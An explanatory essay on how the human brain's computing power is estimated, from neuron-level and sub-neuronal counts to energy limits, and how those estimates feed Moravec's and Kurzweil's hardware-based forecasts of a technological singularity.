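# Computation Below the Level of the Neuron: Estimates of the Brain's Processing Power and What They Mean for a Technological Singularity

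## How brain computation is counted, and why the count matters to the singularity

A brain estimate is an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Scientists have made such estimates since at least the 1950s, including one in a book by the mathematician John von Neumann, published posthumously in 1958. Common estimates treat the neuron, the brain's signalling cell, as a single simple unit, and mostly fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. But some scientists argue that much of the brain's computing happens inside the neuron, in its branches or proteins, and their estimates range from about 10^21 to 10^28.

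The highest estimate, 10^28 operations per second, appeared in the magazine *Wired* in March 2008. It assumes that microtubules (hollow protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton) compute. *Wired* wrote that if they do, the technological singularity would be delayed by decades. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve technology, including themselves, faster than humans can follow or control.

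Estimates of 10^16 and 10^28 operations per second for the brain differ by a factor of a trillion. Neuroscientists disagree far less about how many neurons a brain has or how often they fire, so nearly all of the gap must come from what people choose to count as an operation.

### Neurons, and what a simple model keeps

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on estimates of the brain's computing power for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The basic anatomy was uncontroversial. A neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most of its signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends signals out. The axon splits at its far end, and each tip meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse.

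A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping ions in and out. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that drift across a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell, which slightly raises or lowers that cell's voltage. The synaptic weight is the expected size of this change. Weights change with past activity in both cells, and neuroscientists think lasting changes of this kind underlie learning and memory.

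Writers usually put the number of neurons at 100 billion or, more recently, 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the second figure to four male brains, which show only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five female brains, and its data point to an average between 61 and 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of the brain's processing power, because the whole range spans less than a factor of two, while those estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

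A neuron-level model keeps the wiring, the synaptic weights and the firing threshold. Each model neuron adds up the weights of the synapses where spikes have just arrived and fires if the total reaches the threshold. The model leaves out the shape of the dendrites, where inputs may interact before they reach the cell body, and the way the effect of a spike rises and fades. It also leaves out the chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and alter whole groups of neurons, any contribution from glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and the machinery inside the cell, including microtubules.

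The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to start from different defaults about whether these omissions matter. Some started with simple models that had had some success and wanted a strong reason to add detail, while others started with the full biophysical complexity and wanted a strong reason to leave any of it out. Experiments have not settled the disagreement, partly because nobody can yet record from, or stimulate, all of a neuron's synapses at once. Better instruments might not be enough to settle it. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and manipulate. The methods revealed structure in the data but did not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

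### What FLOP/s measures

Researchers usually estimate the brain's processing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each stored as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. In 2020, a V100 processor, which cost about $10,000, ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17.

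Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure in FLOP/s is a translation, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. We could count one FLOP each time a neuron, or a connection, could fire, or we could count as many FLOPs as it takes to model the cell's dynamics accurately, which is a far larger number. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds figures from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s in the literature and likewise explains the spread by saying that the question has "no canonical answer". It uses 10^16 as a conventional unit for comparing computers and doesn't claim that a machine of that speed would reproduce a mind.

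Besides being fast enough, a computer simulating the brain has to store the synaptic weights and move them to the processor in time. At one byte per weight, 10^15 synapses take up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), the figure that *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) gives for the weights alone. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the memory to store all the weights of his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power.

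Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate and estimates only FLOP/s. This is a reasonable way to isolate one quantity, but it means that matching a brain estimate in FLOP/s does not show that a computer could do a brain's work.

### The basic count

The commonest way to build a brain estimate is to count how often a spike arrives at a synapse anywhere in the brain, and then to assign some number of operations to each arrival:

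FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

Most counts put the number of synapses in the brain between 10^14 and 10^15. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second. In a neuron-level model, each arriving spike changes the voltage of the receiving cell by the synaptic weight. A computer can do that with a single addition, which is one FLOP, so this model needs 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the arriving spikes.

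The firing rate is where estimates quietly go wrong. At one FLOP per arrival, the count depends on the assumed rate as follows:

| Average spikes per second | With 10^14 synapses | With 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| 1 | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 10 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| 100 | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |

Several well-known estimates sit in or near the bottom row. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second and arrived at 10^17 operations per second. A year later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16. At one calculation per second, the same connections would yield 10^14. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses the maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, which is limited by the short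 pause a neuron needs after each spike, and gets 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At one spike per second, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but an average of 100 across the whole brain looks impossible because spikes use so much energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie got 0.94 when he chose values that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

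Recordings from people roughly agree with this. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* (Darcher, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.93 spikes per second across 2,286 units, recorded in 29 epilepsy patients while they watched a film. That is slightly above Lennie's ceiling, but it probably overstates the average for the brain. Nearly half of the units were multi-units, in which the electrode picks up several cells that the software can't separate. The electrodes were mostly in the medial temporal lobe. Electrodes also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which by one estimate make up more than 90% of the cat's primary visual cortex. Even if the true average were 1.93 spikes per second, 100 would be about fifty times too high.

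Assuming 100 spikes per second instead of Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 raises a brain estimate by two to three orders of magnitude without any new biology. Counting time steps inflates estimates in a similar way. A program that updates every synapse once per millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, whether or not any spikes arrive.

Other additions do rest on claims about how neurons work. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted at least 40 FLOPs per spike to capture how a spike's effect at a synapse develops over about 20 milliseconds. Kurzweil's later estimate of 10^19 included 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions among inputs in the dendrites. Claims like these can be checked against experiments on synapses and dendrites, and they should be assessed separately from the arithmetic of firing rates.

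### Three questions under one number

An estimate of the brain's processing power may describe what physically happens in a brain, how much computing power a faithful simulation of it would need, or how much is enough to perform the same tasks.

A count of physical events does not determine either of the other two counts. When a pocket calculator adds two numbers, it performs one addition, but vast numbers of electrons move through its circuits, and simulating them all would take far more computing power than the calculator has.

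The computing power a simulation needs depends on how much of the original it has to reproduce. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches the brain's outputs by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) trained on a person's diary. The program might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Finer detail takes more computing power, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. This is higher than the figure in *Wired*, and it doesn't assume that the brain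 computes with its individual molecules.

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough for a machine to match the brain at particular tasks. One example is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average reviewer's. Only inputs and outputs count, so the machine need not be conscious or work anything like a brain. Carlsmith compares using the brain to estimate this with planning a brick bridge across a river where the only existing bridge is steel. If you correctly worked out how many bricks it would take to do the steel's job, you would know that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that you need that many, since a better design might use far fewer. If somebody asked how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, you would have to ask what they wanted to know.

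A brain estimate of this kind therefore gives an amount of computing power that is sufficient, and the true minimum may be much lower. This also limits what a discovery about microtubules could show. If microtubules did change state 10^28 times per second, anyone who wanted to emulate the brain at that level would need enough computing power to simulate those changes. But the computing power needed to review a paper would go up only if the changes affected the signals that neurons send to other cells in ways that matter to the review, and if no method requiring less computation could do the same job.

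### From the count to a date

The idea of a singularity is older than most estimates of the brain's processing power. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann had spoken of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics reply that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the process could slow down instead of speeding up.

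Good's reasoning does not depend on how many operations the brain performs, but people use that number to predict when machines will reach human intelligence. The hardware argument is that this will happen at about the time affordable computers match the estimate of the brain's processing power. People who use the argument estimate the year by extending the trend in the price of computing. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil expects a thousand dollars of computing to equal the brain's "20 million billion calculations per second" in about twenty years.

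If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about five years. Assuming 100 spikes per second instead of 1 then delays the predicted date of the singularity by ten years. Going from 10^16 to 10^28 takes about 40 doublings, or 60 years, so *Wired*'s "decades" follows if we accept the hardware argument and the higher count.

The usual objection is that a fast computer does nothing without the right software, and Kurzweil concedes in the same piece that software is the more controversial part. In machine learning, developers create the software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a program as capable as a brain could therefore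 be far too slow to train one. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who with Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this type, accepted that software was necessary but thought that computing power determined the pace of progress.

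## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts from computer hardware

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both predicted when $1,000 would buy as much processing power as a human brain, but they estimated the brain's power differently. Moravec took a piece of nervous tissue whose function he understood and estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the same job. Kurzweil multiplied the number of connections between neurons by the number of calculations he assumed each connection performs per second. If neurons do much of their computing internally, Kurzweil's method would give a higher estimate, but Moravec's estimate might not change.

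### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and Moravec's own field, robot vision, had produced programs that do similar work. A human retina has about 100 million neurons but sends its output along only about a million fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. Moravec judged that the retina processes about ten images per second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, which gives:

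10^6 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's figure of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina allows only ten for each of its 100 million neurons, far too few to simulate one. A Physics Forums thread, *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, quotes a 1985 article in the magazine *Byte* in which John Stevens estimated that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to fully simulate ten milliseconds of one retinal cell's activity. Even at three minutes, the simulation would run 18,000 times slower than the real cell. Stevens and Moravec could both be right, since Stevens wanted to simulate the cell's internal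 dynamics and Moravec wanted to reproduce only the retina's output. Moravec's figure for the whole brain allows 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he was assuming very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The weakest step is the multiplication by 100,000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled up the same retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, which raised the estimate to 10^14. With 10^11 neurons in the brain and 10^8 in the retina, the ratio is only 1,000, which would give 10^12. The volume ratio is also rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which shows only that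 the ratio is at least 30,000. A later version of the argument, quoted by the Foresight Institute, compares weights and gets 75,000.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of responses with Moravec's replies, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg also preferred to count neurons. He wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but counting neurons gives a smaller multiplier, which would make the figure too large. Moravec answered that two small neurons take the same materials and energy as one twice the size, and evolution can make either as easily, so we should expect brains to get the most computing out of each unit of volume.

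Sandberg's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and may do more computing in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a good computer equivalent for one. He thought that extrapolating from the retina could either overestimate or underestimate the brain's computing power. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin enough to let light through, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average brain tissue. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, which may have left room for better designs.

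Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a computer running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody has measured that fraction. If Moravec had estimated 10^16 instructions per second, the fraction would have been about 1/3,000, and that might have seemed plausible too.

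Another commentator, Paul Hughes, asked why Moravec ignored the microtubules inside neurons, which Hughes thought would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his comparison treats the retina as a working unit, so it already includes the contribution of every mechanism inside it, unless the retina produces results that nobody yet suspects. This seems right for the retina, because if microtubules help to detect edges, a program that detects the same edges also matches their contribution. But the reply doesn't justify extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain. Neurons in the cortex might rely on internal processing that retinal neurons don't use, in which case the brain would do more computation per cubic centimetre than the retina.

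Moravec extended the price trend to estimate when computers would reach 10^14. In 1990, $1,000 bought a computer that ran a million instructions per second. Reaching 10^14 from there takes about 27 doublings, which at 18 months each ends in 2030. Moravec's own curve was steeper in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to get there before 2030. In the mid-1980s he had predicted 10^13 for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. He was now predicting a hundred times as much computing per dollar by about the same date, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

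### Kurzweil's count of connections

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) repeats his 1999 estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. If he had assumed one calculation per second at each connection instead of 200, his estimate would have been 10^14, the same as Moravec's.

In 2005 Kurzweil gave two figures in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He thought about 10^16 calculations per second would be enough for a "functional simulation" of all the brain's regions. Simulating the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection would take more. (A nonlinearity here means that the joint effect of several inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects.) He calculated this as:

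10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

Without the last factor, the product is 10^16. Kurzweil included that factor to account for synapses and dendrites, so his estimate already covered some processing below the level of the neuron. It did not cover microtubules because he saw no evidence for quantum computing in them, as quoted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*.

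Kurzweil's dates rest on the lower figure. He says in *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine* (2007) that a single neuron is extremely complex to simulate, but that the function of a whole region, such as the cerebellum, is simpler. Moravec's reasoning is similar. This argument could hold even if neurons do a lot of internal computation, but only for regions whose function researchers understand well enough to reproduce without simulating the cells.

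On Kurzweil's 2001 curve, $1,000 buys the processing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of ten billion brains, about 10^26 calculations per second, around 2049. A timeline of his in Computerwoche gives 2020 instead for the first date, with $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then add 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the combined capacity of all living human brains. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no reason why a billion should be the threshold. By the same figures, a single year's new computers would already match all living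 brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that wouldn't be disruptive enough.

Kurzweil's arbitrary threshold leaves room for error in his brain estimate. If that estimate were a billion times too low, the computers built in one year of the mid-2040s would still equal all human brains in processing power. If each brain performed 10^28 operations per second, those computers would have only a thousandth of the processing power of all human brains.

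### Whether the software would be ready

Moravec thought slow hardware had held back AI software. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second, because falling prices led to smaller budgets and more machines rather than faster ones. Researchers' computers then sped up, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998, and within a few years programs could read text and recognise speech, and robots were driving across the country.

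Vision, speech and chess had improved along with computers, but the economist Robin Hanson doubted that this supported Moravec's argument, because many AI researchers had avoided these fields, expecting them to need fast machines. They had chosen problems that they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, where faster computers would not necessarily help. Hanson also asked whether progress would speed up if someone fired most AI researchers and gave the rest supercomputers.

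Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs the same, computing prices halve annually, and success comes in year 20. Firing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest would bring success forward by one year. Keeping only ten would bring it forward to year 14, provided that ten people could make all the discoveries, which Moravec didn't believe. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in such extreme cases, but thought that computing power was the limit at the time. Hanson pointed out that the model still didn't include how many trials researchers would need or how that number depends on their computers. Without this information, we can't use the model to determine whether hardware or people limit progress.

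Later events partly support Moravec. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recounts visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964, whose single-layer network of artificial neurons could recognise printed letters but failed when the font or size changed. Rosenblatt suspected that stacking many layers would fix this. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than researchers had, and they took off only in the mid-2010s. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing power in 2016 as in 1969. Researchers had the right idea decades before they could run it, but this doesn't show that the same is true of every idea AI still needs.

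Kurzweil answered the software objection by arguing that engineers would copy the brain's methods. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, he complained that Lanier had ignored this plan and treated the software as something that would simply appear. Kurzweil expected brain scanners to improve exponentially, with microscopic robots scanning from inside the brain's capillaries by 2030, and models of each region to follow soon after the data. The biologist P. Z. Myers has disputed how much this approach could achieve. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain grows fast but never compares this growth, in years, with that of hardware, so he hasn't shown that the software would arrive in time.

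In another Edge reply he did give a rate for software, estimating that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take about 60 years for programmers' productivity and ten for processors.

Sub-neuronal processing could delay the forecast in a second way, because the plan is to copy the brain. If much of the brain's computing happens in dendrites or proteins, engineers may need finer scans and longer research to work out what each region does, and a calculation of hardware prices doesn't include that time.

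### How many years an underestimate adds

The hardware delay is simple to work out. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every T years, and the true brain estimate is k times the one in the forecast. Each doubling supplies a factor of two, so:

delay = T × log2(k)

The original estimate drops out of the formula, and only the ratio matters. The table starts from 10^16 operations per second.

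| Underestimate | True figure | Doublings | Delay at 1 year per doubling | At 1.5 years | At 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^19 | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10^5 | 10^21 | 17 | 17 years | 25 years | 33 years |
| 10^10 | 10^26 | 33 | 33 years | 50 years | 66 years |
| 10^12 | 10^28 | 40 | 40 years | 60 years | 80 years |

The top row is Kurzweil's own allowance for dendrites and synapses, and the rows for 10^21 and 10^28 mark the usual range of sub-neuronal estimates. All the delays assume that growth continues at the same rate. This is a much stronger assumption for 40 extra doublings than for ten, because 40 extra doublings means computers a trillion times more cost-effective than the original forecast needed.

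Kurzweil made the same argument in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), when the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by only nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

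These delays imply a doubling every ten or eleven months, faster than any column of the table. Kurzweil expected growth to accelerate, for a reason he set out in equations. Computing power is proportional to our knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Because spending on computers grows exponentially too, the growth rate itself keeps rising. In his 2001 essay he fitted a curve of this shape to twentieth-century machines:

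calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve reaches 10^16 in 2023 and 10^28 in about 2053, so accepting the highest microtubule estimate would have moved Kurzweil's date by only 30 years. But the equations only weakly support this, because they assume that each advance in computing makes the next one proportionally easier. If advances get harder to find, the growth rate might not rise.

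### How the forecasts turned out

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match his estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010 and personal computers to do so around 2020. In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku was twenty times as fast as that, but hardware at the price of a personal computer was still far slower. Reaching 10^16 that year would have taken a hundred V100 processors, which alone would have cost about a million dollars, so $1,000 bought about 10^13.

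Kurzweil has since given a higher figure. He told Science Friday that the latest machine on his price chart performs 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or about 1.4 × 10^14 for $1,000. The chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* runs to 2023, and he had forecast 10^16 for that year, about 70 times as much. *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise finds that his own data fell two orders of magnitude short. The interview figures are not fully consistent, since Kurzweil says that performance per dollar has increased 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, but the 1939 value he quotes implies an increase of about 19 quadrillion-fold. That fourfold discrepancy is too small to explain the shortfall.

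The same figure meets Moravec's forecast of 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 several years early. The comparison is only approximate, because Moravec counted instructions while Kurzweil counted calculations, which are not quite the same unit. Sandberg had also warned that instruction counts depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor.

Kurzweil's forecast was too high mostly because he expected the doublings to come faster over time. His 2001 curve implies nearly 18 doublings between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is a little over 13 doublings, and he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. The difference is a factor of about twenty. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2031.

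Kurzweil still expects that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell it from a person in a text conversation, and that the singularity will come around 2045. He writes that we have "kept on schedule". But he has lowered his brain estimate from 10^16 to 10^14, which almost exactly cancels a hundredfold shortfall in hardware. The lower estimate is reasonable, since a realistic firing rate gives about the same number, but a forecast kept on schedule by this change does little to confirm his method. Kurzweil also defends the 2029 date by pointing to what AI systems can already do, such as writing essays and passing bar exams, and that evidence doesn't depend on a brain estimate. In statements from 2022 to 2025, collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he repeats the price trend and stresses that it has continued through war and peace.

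The lower starting point makes the sub-neuronal estimates matter more to the hardware argument. Going from 10^14 to 10^21 calculations per second takes 23 doublings, and going from 10^14 to 10^28 takes 46 or 47. If $1,000 bought about 10^14 calculations per second in 2023 and that number keeps doubling every sixteen months, it will reach 10^21 in the early 2050s and 10^28 in the mid-2080s.

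## Limits set by energy, noise and signals between cells

A sub-neuronal estimate justifies later hardware forecasts only if it is roughly right. Before looking at particular proposals, we can check any such estimate against three general facts about the brain: it runs on about 20 watts, its neurons affect behaviour only through the signals they send, and its molecules are in constant random motion.

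### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At absolute temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least kT ln 2. This minimum is the Landauer limit, and at the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin it is:

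1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased

Cold air outside doesn't lower the limit, because the brain has to release its heat into the blood and skull, which are near body temperature themselves. If the brain spent its whole 20 watts on erasing bits at the minimum cost, it could manage:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

This estimate is generous. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.7 watts it estimates are available for spikes in the cortex, and gets 1.2 × 10^21 logical operations per second.

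Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, also started from 20 watts but got 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second. He took the Landauer limit at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value. He doesn't say how he got this number, but the formula gives it if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), so he probably used the wrong logarithm by mistake.

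If each operation erases one bit, 10^21 operations per second need at least 3 watts, which the brain could supply, but 10^28 need at least 30 million watts.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases more than one bit per operation. A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the 8-bit answer erases at least eight bits, which lowers the maximum on 20 watts to about 9 × 10^20 additions per second. Efficient digital circuits erase about 500 bits when they multiply two 8-bit numbers, which limits them to about 10^19 multiplications per second. But neurons may not work like digital circuits. An analogue device can multiply two 8-bit numbers with four to eight transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000.

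Any comparison of the brain's energy use with the Landauer limit depends on the assumed number of operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* claims that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, 1.26 times the Landauer limit of 2.37 watts. That limit assumes 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, each erasing 128 bits, as if neurons did high-precision digital arithmetic. With 10^15 operations per second, the same calculation would put the brain at about 8,000 times the limit.

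### Computations that erase nothing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. If a computer adds 5 and 3 and keeps only the 8, nobody can recover the two inputs. If it also keeps the 5, it can recover the 3 by subtraction, so it has erased nothing and the operation has no minimum energy use. Computer scientists call such an operation reversible.

In theory, reversible operations can carry out any computation. They leave extra numbers in memory, which the computer has to clear by running some steps backwards, but Carlsmith reports that this adds only a modest factor to the running time and circuit size. Quantum computers are a type of reversible computer, so the limit doesn't cap their operations either, although Sandberg notes that correcting their errors also takes energy.

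A brain that computed reversibly could therefore exceed 7 × 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts. To do so, it would have to keep its inputs and also release almost no heat at each step. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, has said that this would take engineering so precise that today's best devices would look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. A V100 processor uses about a billion times the Landauer limit for each FLOP.

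The brain seems badly suited to reversible computing. It is warm, its parts are large, and its chemical signals travel by diffusion, which always increases entropy. But Frank told Carlsmith that some processes in the brain might still be nearly reversible and play a part in computation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start, without having to convert from a wasteful design.

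To get from the Landauer limit to a maximum in FLOP/s, we have to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both expected something like this to be true. Riedel's reason was that perception has to discard information. For example, trillions of photons from a flying rock may reach your eye, but you only need to learn from them whether to dodge left or right.

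Carlsmith concludes that a machine is very unlikely to need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain's performance, but he doesn't treat this as a strict physical limit. The arguments he finds strongest concern how much energy brain cells actually use, and they hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

### What cells actually spend

Cells get most of their energy from a molecule called ATP. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer limit, and the brain can split at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. If every operation takes at least one ATP molecule, that is also the maximum number of operations per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would lower the maximum to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

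Known signalling uses far more energy than this. A spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, enough energy to erase nearly 10^11 bits at the Landauer limit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* gives a lower figure for the energy per spike, but it is still enough to erase 7.8 billion bits. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit of information. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, likewise estimated that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the physical minimum, not counting the much larger amount of energy used for communication.

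The whole brain's energy use gives a similar ratio. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) divides the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second by 20 watts and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Each operation then uses between 10 million and 100 million times the Landauer limit, though this attributes all of the brain's energy use to its synapses.

Communication takes a lot of energy in computers too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures for a chip that uses roughly 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two 32-bit numbers from memory as to add them. Signals in the brain also have to be fast and reliable, and evolution seems to have traded some information for lower energy use. According to *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus would transmit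 more information if its currents were larger, but its actual currents transmit the most information per unit of energy.

All this leaves little energy for a large hidden computation. A process inside neurons that used one watt, a twentieth of the brain's supply, could perform about 10^19 operations per second if each operation used one ATP molecule. Even at the Landauer limit, one watt would allow only 3.4 × 10^20 irreversible operations per second.

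The best reply is that molecules can be much more efficient than spikes. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Kempes and colleagues, who found that cells assemble proteins using only about ten times the minimum energy set by the Landauer bound. Other processes inside a neuron therefore need not be as wasteful as spikes, but the energy spikes use does make estimates based on known signals come out low. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the energy a spike needs to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. He got 2 × 10^15 jumps per second and concluded that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, about the usual neuron-level range.

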